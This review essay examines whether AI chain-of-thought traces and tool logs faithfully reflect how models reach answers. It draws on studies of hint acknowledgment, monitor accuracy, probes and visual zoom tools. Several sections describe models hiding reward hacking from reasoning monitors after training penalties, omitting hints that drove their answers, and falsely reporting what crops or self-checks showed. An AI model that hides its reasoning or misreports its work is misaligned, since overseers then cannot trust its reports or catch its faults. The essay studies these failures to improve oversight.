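Newer models still write convincing but faulty proofs. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (Petrov, Dekoninck et al., 2026) compared the style of proofs by models such as GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. It first excluded faulty proofs, because models that failed to solve a problem often wrote "elegant-looking but incorrect proofs". Without this filter, weaker models would have scored well for simplicity with proofs that were simple but wrong.

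In medicine, researchers more often grade the conclusion than the argument. *MamaReason* (Adewuyi, Adepoju and colleagues, 2026) tested a model adapted for maternal and child health on 434 case descriptions. In 94 cases, the model's first attempt ended without a usable answer. Its reasoning had already stated a definite diagnosis in 75 of those cases, but an automatic grader accepted only 41 of these diagnoses. The grader did not assess whether the patient's symptoms and test results supported the diagnosis. To measure the validity of the reasoning, doctors would have to judge that support separately from whether the diagnosis was right.

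### Does knowing the answer help to find the error?

If validity predicts correctness, a reader who can spot false steps can use them to judge whether an answer is right. Yeadon and colleagues asked eight language models to monitor the physics solutions for errors. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of flawed solutions that a monitor flagged and the share of sound ones that it passed. Guessing scores 0.5. The monitors averaged 0.64 without being given the right answer, and the best, Claude Fable 5, scored 0.84. On average, they identified the exact first false step in only 26% of flawed solutions.

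When Yeadon and colleagues told the monitors the right answer, the average rose to 0.80. The monitors passed more of the sound solutions (76%, up from 66%) and flagged more of the solutions with wrong answers, where they could detect an error from the mismatch alone. But they got no better at finding errors in the 24 flawed solutions with right answers, even though the instructions included a warning that a right answer does not imply sound reasoning. A program that only compared final answers would have scored 0.89.

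Yeadon and colleagues then took solutions with wrong answers and told seven of the monitors that those answers were correct. The share of solutions the monitors flagged was 66 percentage points lower than when they had the true answer. In 177 cases, a monitor had found the exact first error without the answer. When given the false answer, the monitor passed the same solution as sound in 98 of those cases.

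Conversely, the monitors flagged sound solutions 58 percentage points more often when they were shown a wrong answer presented as correct. In 83% of the newly flagged cases, they marked a step in the reasoning as wrong instead of just reporting that the conclusion did not match the answer they were given.

Some real answer keys are also wrong. Yeadon and colleagues closely reviewed 99 physics questions from the benchmark and judged that 16 had a reference answer that was incorrect or physically impossible. A monitor that relies on such a key could pass a faulty derivation or report a mistake in a sound one. Yeadon and colleagues therefore recommend also testing monitors without the answer, to see whether they can check the reasoning itself.

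## Does written reasoning report what produced the answer?

Even a monitor that caught every false step in a chain of thought could not detect whether those steps affected the answer. The small model that wrote about canned peas before correctly answering a question about sharks produced an unfaithful trace, meaning one that did not reflect how it reached the answer. The mismatch was obvious there, but a relevant and well-argued trace can also be unfaithful, and closer reading won't reveal it. Researchers therefore test for this by changing the question or the reasoning and seeing what happens to the answer.

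### Planting a hint

Turpin and colleagues introduced the hint test in 2023. They planted cues that pointed to a particular answer, such as an opinion attributed to an expert. Young recounts in *Lie to Me* (2026) that the cues swayed the models' answers but did not appear in their reasoning.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, use a simple version of the test. They ask a model a multiple-choice question and note its answer, say B. Then they ask again with an added hint that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is C, an option picked at random from those the model did not choose. When the model switches to C, they count its reasoning as faithful if it mentions the professor and unfaithful if it doesn't. They leave out questions on which the model does not switch to C, because there is no sign that the hint had any effect.

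Some switches to the hinted answer are coincidences. When a model is about equally likely to give several answers, any change to the prompt can change which one it gives. On a question with four options, about one in three of these switches would land on the hinted option by chance. Unless researchers correct for this, they will mark some traces as unfaithful for not mentioning a hint that made no difference.

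In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic planted six kinds of hint in questions from MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions in 57 subjects, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39% of the time. The traces that left out the hint tended to be longer, so a reader who took length as a sign of care would have trusted them more.

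Young tested 12 open-weight models with the same six kinds of hint. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 of 35,856 attempts. In those cases, the rate at which the reasoning acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training predicted this rate better than its size did. So not all reasoning models have rates as low as those of 2025.

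A keyword search found acknowledgments of the hint in about 87.5% of the traces but in only 28.6% of the final answers. Young suggests that the models recognise the hint's influence and then suppress mention of it in their answers. But final answers are usually much shorter than the reasoning and leave out most of it, so the gap could arise without suppression.

These percentages are approximate, because it is hard to judge whether a trace acknowledges a hint. For example, a model might mention the professor only at the end, to note that the professor agrees. When Young applied three classification methods to the same 10,276 cases, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. On hints that appealed to someone's opinion, agreement between methods was as low as 0.06, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Such disagreement can't easily explain a 50-point difference between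 models, but it could explain many of the smaller differences.

### Cutting the reasoning short

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) changed the reasoning while keeping the question the same. A 175-billion-parameter model answered multiple-choice questions after writing a chain of thought, typically about four sentences long. The researchers then cut each chain off after its first sentence, its second, and so on, and asked the model for an answer each time. If the model gives the same answer with no reasoning as with all of it, the reasoning may be *post hoc*, meaning written after the answer was fixed.

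They summarised each task by how often the answers from shortened reasoning differed from the final one, averaged over the places where they cut. A score of 0 means that cutting the reasoning never changed the answer. Five of their eight tasks show the range:

| Task | Dependence on reasoning | Right without reasoning | Right with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra problems) | 0.44 | 28% | 43% |
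| LogiQA (logic questions) | 0.26 | 42% | 43% |
| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 0.12 | 71% | 66% |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 0.07 | 82% | 84% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 96% | 96% |

The reasoning changed the model's answer more than 60% of the time on AQuA but less than 10% of the time on the school science tasks. On LogiQA, the reasoning often changed the answer but raised accuracy by only one percentage point, so the model must have switched from right answers to wrong ones almost as often as from wrong to right.

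In another test, Lanham and colleagues inserted a mistake into the model's reasoning and let it continue from there. In one problem, 30% of the people in an imaginary country own a television, and 24% of those owners have at least four. The model correctly multiplied the two figures to get 7.2%. When the researchers changed the 24% to 20%, the model calculated 6%, which was not among the answer options, and chose 4.67%. The model had used the altered figure, which led it to a wrong answer.

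Written reasoning could also help in ways a reader can't see. The extra tokens might give the model more room to compute, or the choice of words might carry a hidden code. Lanham and colleagues tested the first idea by replacing the reasoning with rows of dots, which did not improve accuracy. They tested the second by rewording the reasoning, and accuracy stayed about the same. Both results suggest the model was using the ordinary meaning of the text, at least on these tasks.

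Truncation tests can't prove that a trace is faithful or unfaithful. Lanham and colleagues accept that post hoc reasoning may be accurate. A doctor who recognises measles at a glance, for example, can still truthfully say that the rash led to the diagnosis. And reasoning that does change the answer may leave out something else that also changed it.

### One trace, two verdicts

Zaman and Srivastava applied several of the tests to the same traces, from three small models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and showed how much the results can differ. In every combination of model, task and hint, the hint test marked at least 80% of the traces as unfaithful.

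They then took these supposedly unfaithful traces and replaced the reasoning with three dots, leaving the hint in place. This changed the answer more than 20% of the time for many combinations of model and hint, and about 60% of the time for one of them. In the cases where the answer changed, the reasoning had helped to produce the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. For example, the professor's opinion might have led the model to write an argument for C, and that argument led it to answer C.

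Zaman and Srivastava conclude that such a trace is incomplete rather than unfaithful, because a short text can't list everything that influenced a computation spread across billions of parameters. They sampled up to 128 traces per question and estimated the chance that at least one of *k* traces would mention the hint. With the professor's hint, the chance was close to 90% for Gemma-3-4B at *k* = 16 but stayed below 50% for the other two models. Drawing more samples made little difference when the hint was hidden in metadata or in a pattern of black squares.

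The 90% sounds more reassuring than it is. If every trace had a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, the chance that at least one of 16 would mention it is

1 − (1 − 0.13)¹⁶ ≈ 0.89

A user normally sees one trace, which at that rate would omit the hint 87% of the time. Scientists who want to know how a model works can fairly distinguish incomplete traces from unfaithful ones. That distinction matters less to a reader deciding whether to believe answer C, because the trace leaves out that the model chose C partly because a professor endorsed it.

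### When does a model settle on its answer?

In 2026, Boppana, Ma and colleagues, in *Reasoning Theater* (2026), examined much longer traces from two large open-weight models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. They wanted to know whether models keep writing as if they were undecided after they have settled on an answer, which they call *performative* reasoning. At many points along each trace, they tried to predict the model's final answer in three ways:

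| Method | What it uses | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | The model's internal activations up to that point | Whether the final answer is already present inside the model |
| Forced answer | The same model, which has to answer immediately | What the model would say if it stopped there |
| Monitor | The text so far, read by another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Whether a reader could tell which answer the model has settled on |

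The monitor could also reply that the text did not yet point to an answer. Simple probes that looked at one token at a time did little better than chance, so Boppana and colleagues used a probe that learned which parts of the trace to give most weight. All three methods predict the model's answer, whether or not that answer is right.

On MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of MMLU whose questions mostly require recall, the probe and the forced answers were highly accurate from the start of the trace, while the monitor reached similar accuracy only later. On GPQA-Diamond, the hardest part of GPQA, all three methods started near chance and improved gradually as the model wrote.

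Boppana and colleagues measured the difference by comparing how quickly the probe and the monitor improved along the trace. A score of 0 means they improved at the same rate. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.417 on the recall questions and 0.012 on the hard ones. GPT-OSS showed a smaller contrast, scoring 0.435 and 0.227, so on hard questions its text was a less reliable guide than DeepSeek-R1's to when the model had settled on an answer.

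On a question about the meaning of the term "New World Order", the probe predicted DeepSeek-R1's answer with more than 90% confidence before the model had written anything. The model still wrote that it needed to recall the term, and went through all four options three times. On another question, about what a line of code would print in Python 3, the model first followed the rules of Python 2, and the probe's confidence in the resulting answer rose to 90%. At the 38th step, the model noted that the rules had changed between versions and corrected itself, and the probe's prediction changed at about the same time.

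Much of the text DeepSeek-R1 wrote on easy questions was unnecessary. When Boppana and colleagues stopped the model as soon as the probe's confidence reached 95%, it used 68% fewer tokens on MMLU-Redux and kept 97% of its accuracy. The small loss suggests that the later text occasionally corrected an answer that had seemed settled.

A model that writes "wait" and reconsiders seems to be checking its work. Boppana and colleagues tested whether these moments reflect real uncertainty by comparing traces in which the probe stayed at least 90% confident throughout with all the others. Reconsiderations, sudden realisations and backtracking made up 2.0% of the steps in the confident traces and 4.5% in the rest.

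The paper's summary says these moments occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in belief, but these figures don't support so strong a claim. If both groups of traces were equally long, about a quarter of the moments would still fall in traces where the probe's prediction stayed steady. The timing was also inconsistent. On recall questions, DeepSeek-R1 was twice as likely to reconsider in the ten steps after a shift in the probe's prediction as at other times, but this did not hold on the hard questions. In GPT-OSS, the written change of mind tended to come before the shift. A "wait" is therefore modest evidence that the model was unsure at some point in its answer, but it doesn't reliably mark when the model's prediction changed.

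### Are traces more faithful on hard questions or on easy ones?

Boppana and colleagues found that the written reasoning tracked the model's internal state most closely on hard questions. This fits the results of Lanham and colleagues, whose model depended least on its reasoning on easy questions. But Chen and colleagues found the reverse. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged hints 44% less often, in relative terms, on GPQA than on the easier MMLU, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 32% less often.

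The conflict is more likely to come from what the two recent studies measure than from their materials, since both used versions of DeepSeek-R1 and of the same two benchmarks. Boppana and colleagues asked when the model settled on an answer and whether the text showed it. Chen and colleagues asked whether the text named one particular cause of the answer.

A single trace can do well on one of these measures and badly on the other. Suppose a model is given a hard chemistry question with a planted hint that the answer is C. Over 40 steps of work, it gradually shifts toward C, partly because the hint leads it to give more weight to arguments for C. The text and the probe would show this shift at the same time, so the reasoning would count as genuine. But the hint test would count the same reasoning as unfaithful if the text never mentioned the hint.

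Planting a hint also gives the model an answer it can adopt without the many written steps a GPQA question might otherwise require. Chen and colleagues limit their warning to settings like theirs, in which the model does not need written reasoning to do the task. The hinted questions may therefore resemble recall questions more than their difficulty suggests.

The hint test counts only answers that changed, so it also captures different kinds of cases on easy and hard questions. A model that can answer an easy question correctly will seldom switch to a hinted answer. When it does switch, the hint contradicts an answer the model could have worked out, and its written reasoning may be more likely to mention the contradiction. On a hard question, the model might have no firm answer for the hint to contradict. This could lower the acknowledgment rate on hard questions even if difficulty had no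 effect on models' tendency to disclose what influenced them, though neither study tested this.

The results are therefore compatible. On a hard question, a reader has more reason to think the written steps helped produce the answer, but the steps may still omit other things that influenced it. Applying the probe to hinted traces at several levels of difficulty would show how often steps that helped produce the answer also leave out another influence on it.

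### Can an incomplete trace still be useful?

Written reasoning can be useful to an observer even if it omits some of what produced the answer. A company that wants to catch a coding model cheating on its tests, for example, only needs the reasoning to reveal the cheating. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) calls this kind of usefulness *monitorability* and defines it as the ability of a monitor to predict properties of interest about a model's behaviour. It depends on the monitor as well as the model, because a more capable monitor may extract more from the same text.

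OpenAI built 13 evaluations to measure how well a monitor can understand a model's behaviour from its written reasoning. Some make a change, such as adding a hint, and test whether the monitor can tell why the model's behaviour changed. Others use problems with only a few possible solutions, such as mathematics problems that require particular theorems, and test whether the monitor can identify which one the model used. The rest test whether the monitor can predict something researchers can measure independently, such as whether a program cheats its tests.

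The score, *g-mean²*, multiplies the share of cases the monitor flags among those with the property by the share it clears among those without it. A monitor that catches 90% of cheating and clears 80% of honest work scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. One that flags everything scores 0, because it clears nothing, and tossing a coin scores 0.25.

In almost every setting, monitors that read the reasoning did much better than monitors that saw only the model's actions and final outputs. Models that reasoned for longer were also easier to monitor. This is compatible with the finding that unfaithful traces tend to be longer, because OpenAI compared amounts of reasoning across its whole set of evaluations, while Chen and colleagues compared individual traces after planting a hint.

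Monitorability varied with the property being monitored. It was very low on Scruples, which tests whether a monitor can detect reasoning about pleasing the user. Similarly, Young found that models acknowledged hints based on someone's opinion only 53.9% of the time, one of the lowest rates among the six kinds of hint. High monitorability for one property therefore doesn't guarantee it for another, including correctness. Yeadon and colleagues tested monitors that read complete physics solutions and found them only moderately good at telling sound reasoning from flawed reasoning.

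Monitors did better when OpenAI asked the model follow-up questions, such as whether it had used the hint in a meaningful way, especially if the model had originally reasoned only briefly. Most of the improvement came from the reasoning the model wrote before replying to these questions. The replies alone helped less, so a user who asks a model how it reached an answer may miss what a monitor could find.

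OpenAI also found that a smaller model that reasons for longer is easier to monitor than a larger one that reasons briefly, and can roughly match it. But the smaller model uses more computing power and may be slightly less capable. OpenAI calls these drawbacks a "monitorability tax". The larger model may be harder to monitor because it can do more of the work internally, without writing it down. Changes to a model's design could have the same effect. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relays a press report that OpenAI's Astra model would use "recurrent depth", a technique that lets a model work outside the usual sequence of reasoning.

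These evaluations support relying on written reasoning as one safeguard among several. But they may not resemble real misbehaviour closely enough, and models may behave differently if they recognise a test. OpenAI also found that two of its large reinforcement learning runs did not meaningfully reduce monitorability. Two runs can't show that the same will be true of future training, especially if that training is applied to the reasoning itself.

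### What happens when training penalises the reasoning

In one training run, Google mistakenly applied a penalty for reward hacking to a model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means earning the reward without properly doing the task. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives this example as a reason for not penalising what a model writes in its reasoning.

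Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run that was not part of any production model. During the run, hacking-related words became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features associated with hacking became 26% more frequent in its solutions. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

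Anyone tracking the model's vocabulary would have concluded that it was cheating much less, when it was probably cheating more. Suppose the number of hacks rose by 26%, as the signs of hacking did. For every 100 hacks at the start, the model would have mentioned 89 and left 11 unmentioned. By the end there would have been 126, with 80 mentioned and 46 unmentioned. Unmentioned hacks would have quadrupled, while mentioned ones would have fallen by only about 10%. The much larger fall in vocabulary could mean that the model wrote less about each hack, or that it stopped discussing hacks it was only considering.

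In a comparable run where the penalty could no longer affect the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. The penalty therefore probably caused the decline, but one small run and one comparison can't show how large the effect would be elsewhere.

Models can also leave shortcuts out of their written reasoning without any such penalty. Chen and colleagues trained models in settings where exploiting planted hints earned rewards. The models learned to exploit the hints, but in most of these settings the exploit appeared in their reasoning less than 2% of the time. For Google's model, almost 90% of hacks appeared in the reasoning at the start. The difference may come from the kind of shortcut, because copying a hinted answer takes no planning, while cheating on a more complicated task might require steps the model has to write down.

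### Faithful mistakes and unfaithful right answers

Even a perfect test of faithfulness would not show whether an answer was right. In the television problem, the altered reasoning determined the model's choice of 4.67%. It was also a reasonably faithful account of that choice, since it included the wrong figure, the multiplication and the jump to an option that did not match the result. The answer was still wrong, because of the mistake recorded in the trace.

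Across the tasks that Lanham and colleagues used, the model was most accurate where its answers depended least on its written reasoning. It was right 96% of the time on ARC Easy, where the reasoning hardly affected its answers, and 43% of the time on AQuA, where the reasoning affected them most. Difficulty explains this pattern, because the model needed to reason only when it didn't already know the answer. Someone who trusted answers more when they clearly depended on the written reasoning would therefore have trusted the model most on AQuA, where it was usually wrong.

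Unfaithful reasoning can also accompany right answers. Young describes an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 solved 445 logic puzzles with hints. The model acknowledged 94.6% of the harmful hints but fewer than 2% of the helpful ones. A helpful hint makes a right answer more likely, so the model probably gave many right answers with reasoning that didn't mention the hint.

A faithful trace gives the reader a better idea of what to check. If a model always adopts a professor's opinion and the professor is right 60% of the time, the model will be too, whether or not it mentions the professor. If it does mention the professor, the reader can look into how reliable the professor is on that subject. If it presents the answer as its own calculation, the reader may instead check algebra that had no influence on the result.

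## Does calling a tool mean that the model used what it returned?

When a model zooms into an image, the tool log proves that the model requested a crop and received one, but not that what the model then wrote describes the crop, or that the crop affected the answer. A tool log still seems harder to fake than a chain of thought, which the model writes entirely by itself, because other software produces part of the log.

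### Swapping the crop

Zhao and colleagues, whose tests produced the "Mickey Mouse" answers, measured how often models misreport what their crops show. They used the visual search benchmark V*, which marks the object each question is about (the target). After a model's first zoom request, they returned either a crop centred on the target or a random crop without it. Another language model then judged whether the model's response stated that the target was visible.

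| Model | Denied a visible target | Claimed to see an absent target | Right about the crop |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 1.6% | 98.8% | 50.0% |
| PixelReasoner | 2.3% | 56.9% | 70.8% |
| CodeV | 87.9% | 0.7% | 55.2% |
| FaithTwI | 8.7% | 2.2% | 94.5% |

Zhao and colleagues trained FaithTwI to fix the problem. Among the older models, DeepEyes reported the target as visible equally often whether or not it was there, so these reports carried no information about its presence. CodeV had the opposite bias and rarely reported the target as visible, but it was about 17 times as likely to do so when the target was present (12.1% against 0.7%). Its negative reports were very weak evidence that the target was absent, because it gave them in almost every case.

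Four people labelled a sample of the responses and agreed with the automatic judge on 95.6% of the replaced crops. When the models' own first crops missed the target, DeepEyes and PixelReasoner still claimed to see it more than 90% of the time, so the false claims were not a reaction to artificial crops. PixelReasoner also claimed to see the target in 95% of plain grey or black images, which should have been the easiest to reject.

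Zooming in again looks like careful checking, but it did not mean that CodeV had noticed a problem. CodeV zoomed again in 76% of cases where a crop missed the target, but it also denied seeing the target in most crops that showed it.

On about 84% of questions, DeepEyes stated or implied its final answer before it received the first crop. Asked about the colour of a cart, for example, it wrote that the cart was green, chose that option and only then zoomed in. Early answers can't explain the other two models' errors, because PixelReasoner did so on only 22% of questions and CodeV on 8%.

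### How training can make tool calls decorative

Tool access changed the accuracy of these three models by only −2 to +3 percentage points across three benchmarks. Zhao and colleagues write that all three models called the tool on more than 94% of questions. Their detailed results support this for DeepEyes and CodeV, but show that PixelReasoner called it on only 41% to 76% of questions, depending on the benchmark.

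To find out how this happened, they repeated DeepEyes' reinforcement learning and tested the model as it trained. The reward depended on the final answer and did not check what the model wrote about a crop. Accuracy on V* without tools rose from 71.9% to 83.3%, false claims to see the target rose from 51.7% to 100%, and denials of a visible target fell from 24.6% to zero.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that the training questions caused the problem. If a model can answer a question from the whole image, it earns the same reward whether it reads the crop or ignores it. As the model gets better at reading whole images, it can answer more questions this way. Always claiming to see the target is also usually right, because most crops contain it. With its own crops, the released version of DeepEyes was right about the target's presence 74% of the time, even though it almost never reported an absence.

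CodeV's developers also rewarded the model for zooming into the right region, to try to make its tool use more faithful. That reward depends on which rectangle the model requests, so a model can earn it and still misdescribe the image it gets back, as CodeV did.

For FaithTwI, Zhao and colleagues selected questions on which the crop made a difference. They had the current model answer each candidate question from the whole image alone, and again with the correct crop supplied. They kept the question if

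accuracy with the crop − accuracy without it ≥ δ

where δ is a minimum improvement that they chose in advance. They repeated the selection throughout training, because a question that needs a crop at the start may not need one later. About 23% of the questions they checked passed. They also gave the model a small extra reward for answering correctly without the tool when it could do so reliably.

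The finished model made real use of its crops. On HR-Bench 8K, a benchmark of very large images, it scored 77.3% with the tool and 71.5% without it. But the selection of questions was not the main reason for its honesty about crops. Before reinforcement learning, Zhao and colleagues had trained it on 1,000 worked examples, some of which showed a model noticing that a crop had missed the target and trying again. They then tested what happened without each ingredient:

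| Training | Denied a visible target | Claimed to see an absent target |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 8.7% | 2.2% |
| No question selection or extra reward | 8.9% | 7.4% |
| No worked examples | 0.0% | 96.3% |

Training on questions that needed the crop was therefore not enough to teach the model to describe the crop accurately. The version without worked examples still answered 88.0% of V* questions correctly, close to the full method's 90.1%. These scores alone would have given little reason to suspect that it reported seeing the target in almost every crop.

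### Does the answer depend on the crop?

A false comment about a crop doesn't prove that the crop had no effect on the answer. Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use*, tested the answers directly. They replaced every crop a model requested with a random piece of the same image and let the model continue to the end. These are the results for five of their six models on V*:

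| Model | No tool | Real crops | Random crops |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 83.3% | 83.3% | 83.8% |
| Thyme | 80.2% | 83.2% | 82.2% |
| PixelReasoner | 81.2% | 84.8% | 82.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 84.2% | 91.1% | 30.4% |
| Mini-o3 | 82.3% | 87.8% | 23.6% |

DeepEyes did equally well with real crops, random crops and no crops. Mini-o3 and Qwen3-VL-8B did far worse with random crops than with no tool, so the loss of useful evidence can't fully explain the drop. These models often detected that the crop did not match their request and called the tool again, and 85% of Mini-o3's attempts reached the limit on tool calls. Accuracy remained well below normal even when Wang and colleagues made the models answer at the limit. The drop in accuracy overstates how much the models depended on the crops, but it shows that they used what the crops contained.

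Wang and colleagues also measured what each crop contributed. They interrupted the model after a crop and read off the probability it gave to each answer option. The right answer's lead is

g = P(right answer) − P(most likely wrong answer)

and the crop's contribution is the lead after the real crop minus the lead after a random one:

visual evidence gain = g(real crop) − g(random crop)

For DeepEyes, the lead grew by an average of 0.41 after a real crop and 0.36 after a random one. Most of the increase therefore came from making the call, regardless of which crop came back. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the lead grew by 0.20 after a real crop and hardly at all after a random one.

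A gain near zero can mean that the model was already almost certain of the right answer, rather than that it ignored the crop. In 64% of Qwen3-VL-8B's calls, the lead was already above 0.95, and the crop added almost nothing on average. In its other calls, the real crop's contribution averaged 0.55. Qwen3-VL-8B therefore used its crops when it needed them, but many of its calls were unnecessary.

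### Necessary calls and redundant ones

A crop is necessary if it shows a relevant detail that a careful viewer could not make out before, and redundant if it shows something that was already clear or nothing relevant. Zhao, Wang and Yang (*R²*, 2026) looked for questions that need the tool by having Qwen3-VL-8B answer each question five times with a zoom tool and five times without. They counted the tool as beneficial for a question if the model used it in at least three of the five attempts, was right at least four times with it, and was right at most twice without it.

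By this standard, the tool helped on at most 12.4% of the questions in any of seven benchmarks. On V*, it helped on none, and the model reliably answered 63% of the questions with or without the tool. But the result depends on the model. When Mini-o3 did the zooming, the tool helped on 12% of V* questions.

Individual calls can be redundant even on a question that needs the tool. Another language model labelled 29% of Qwen3-VL-8B's calls as redundant on one benchmark and 14% on another. To find such calls without a second model, Zhao, Wang and Yang compared how probable the model's next piece of reasoning was after the crop the tool returned and after random crops. If the reasoning was about as probable after random crops, the returned crop probably contributed little. This comparison distinguished necessary calls from redundant ones with an AUROC of 0.77 on the first benchmark and 0.64 on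 the second, so it is informative but far from reliable.

Most redundant calls seem to waste computing power without making the answer worse. When Zhao, Wang and Yang added a training penalty aimed at redundant calls, the number of calls fell by 12% and average accuracy stayed at 68%. Penalising every call cut tool use by more than half, but also lowered accuracy on questions that benefit from the tool from 75.9% to 70.7%.

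On up to 3% of the questions in each benchmark, though, Qwen3-VL-8B was usually right without the zoom tool and usually wrong with it. The penalty on redundant calls raised accuracy on these questions from 47.6% to 61.5%. A log with many zooms could therefore record useful searching, harmless repetition or zooming that led the model from a right answer to a wrong one.

Whether a model's decision to zoom is a useful sign that a question requires a closer look also depends on training. *ZoomLynx* (Wei, Shi and colleagues, 2026) introduced a benchmark, Aperture-580, that separates questions a model can answer using the whole image from those that require zooming in. Before training, the paper's model zoomed on 83% of the questions that required it and 75% of those that did not. After training on examples of both kinds, it zoomed on 87% and 28%, respectively.

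### Recovering from a bad crop

Wei and colleagues tested how well a second zoom, which looks like good evidence of care, makes up for an unhelpful first one. They forced the first crop to miss most or all of the relevant region for 150 questions from each of two benchmarks. They then counted how often the model zoomed again, how often a later crop covered at least half of the region, and how often the model also answered correctly.

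| Benchmark and model | Zoomed again | Found the region | Found it and answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZoomBench, before training | 82.7% | 52.7% | 28.7% |
| ZoomBench, after training | 96.7% | 56.7% | 36.0% |
| Aperture-580, before training | 95.3% | 70.0% | 40.7% |
| Aperture-580, after training | 99.3% | 89.3% | 56.0% |

After training, the model zoomed again 97% of the time on ZoomBench but recovered completely only 36% of the time. The 36% may slightly understate recovery, because ZoomBench marks large regions and a smaller crop could still have shown the decisive detail.

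Even finding the right region did not guarantee a right answer. On Aperture-580, the trained model found the region in 134 of the 150 cases but answered only 84 of those correctly. In one example, four versions of the model all located an umbrella but misread its colour. In another, two of them correctly answered a question about a sign that their crops had missed.

### When tools help

Tools can still improve accuracy. *Science Edge Evaluation* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on 1,116 questions about laboratory data, such as spectra and microscope images. All the models could search the web, and ten could also run code. Compared with answers without tools, 1,150 answers changed from wrong to right and 681 from right to wrong, a net gain of 469, or an average of about 4 percentage points per model. The best model, Gemini 4 Argon, improved only from 54.9% to 56.1%, while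 Qwen3.8 Flash improved from 36.6% to 45.5%.

Many of these changes had nothing to do with the tools, because a model can answer the same question differently on a second try. A language model examined the logs, and experts reviewed its conclusions. They attributed 708 of the corrections and 250 of the new errors to the tools, a ratio of almost three to one. The remaining 442 corrections and 431 new errors nearly cancel out, as one would expect of random variation.

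Nearly half of the corrections attributed to tools came from looking up a fact, and more than a third came from using code to analyse an image. The new errors had more varied causes. In about half of them, the model handled the tool's evidence badly, for example by relying too much on what it had retrieved. In others, it chose the wrong operation, misread the output or kept going without reaching a conclusion.

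Tools help most when a simple operation turns a hard problem into an easy one. In *Visual serial processing deficits explain divergences in human and VLM reasoning*, Budny, Ghods and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's o3 tools that could crop and rotate images. The model became almost perfect at judging whether two rotated shapes matched, and it counted separate objects without error. The tools did not improve its counting when the objects overlapped, because no crop could isolate a single object. How well a tool call predicts a correct answer can therefore depend heavily on the task.

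### Checks that do not catch the error

Coding agents, which write and run their own programs, leave longer logs. *An Exam for Active Observers* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) tested three such agents on 85 visual puzzles, such as tracing a path through a maze or counting tangled loops. People solved 96.1% of the puzzles, taking about half a minute per puzzle.

| Agent | Solved without tools | Solved with code | Tool calls per puzzle |
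|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Opus 4.8) | 2.4% | 24.7% | 53 |
| Codex (GPT-5.5) | 10.6% | 37.6% | 34 |
| Claude Code (Fable 5) | 3.5% | 50.6% | 39 |

Code helped all three agents a great deal, but the agent that made the most tool calls solved the fewest puzzles. About half of its calls were to look at images, which is how an agent would check its own work. Three agents are too few to establish a pattern, but they show that many tool calls need not mean a reliable result.

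The agents' mistakes show why. One puzzle asked how many enclosed regions a network of lines contained. Codex used a formula that follows from Euler's work on such networks:

enclosed regions = lines − junctions + 1

Its program detected 67 lines and 56 junctions, and Codex correctly calculated 67 − 56 + 1 = 12. The network actually had 77 lines and 68 junctions, which gives 10. The program had confused the lines with the texture of a cobbled surface. Codex called this calculation a check, but the formula could not detect errors in the counts.

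In a maze puzzle, a Claude Code agent's program mistook a shadowed hedge for a path and joined two openings that were not connected. The agent drew the route on the image and wrote that the route never crossed a hedge. Zhang and colleagues note that a glance at that drawing would have shown the mistake. The agent misreported its own drawing, much as DeepEyes misreported its crops.

A log makes it easy to catch an agent that reports a check it never ran. When a check uses a tool, the log records the request and the result, so a program can look for both. If an agent writes that all the tests passed but the log contains no test run, the claim is false or at least unsupported. When a model only claims in its written chain of thought to have "performed multiple checks", as one did in Dai and Fan's counting test, the reader has to search the text for them.

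A check that ran but could not have failed is harder to catch. Suppose an agent fixes a mistake in how an online shop calculates refunds, then runs 200 tests, all of which pass. If none of them involves a refund, they would have passed before the fix too, so the passes are no evidence of whether the fix works. A reviewer can check for this by running the same tests on the old code, where at least one should fail if the tests cover the mistake.

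Citations have a similar weakness. A search log can show that a model opened a page, but a reader still has to check whether the page supports the sentence that cites it. Even an accurate citation may not support the conclusion. For example, a paper might correctly report the usual melting point of a plastic, while the measurements in the question come from an unusual sample. A model that trusted the paper over the measurements would answer incorrectly despite citing a genuine source. The largest group of tool-introduced errors in Han and colleagues' study includes this kind of mistake, where a model gives retrieved information too much weight relative to the data in the question.

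## Do people trust an answer more because its reasoning looks careful?

A chain of thought, heatmap or tool log can contain evidence that an answer is wrong, but the reader may overlook it. Researchers test this by showing people a model's answers with and without a trace. They measure three easily confused outcomes: how sure people feel about an answer (*confidence*), how often they accept it (*agreement*), and how well they tell right answers from wrong ones (*discrimination*).

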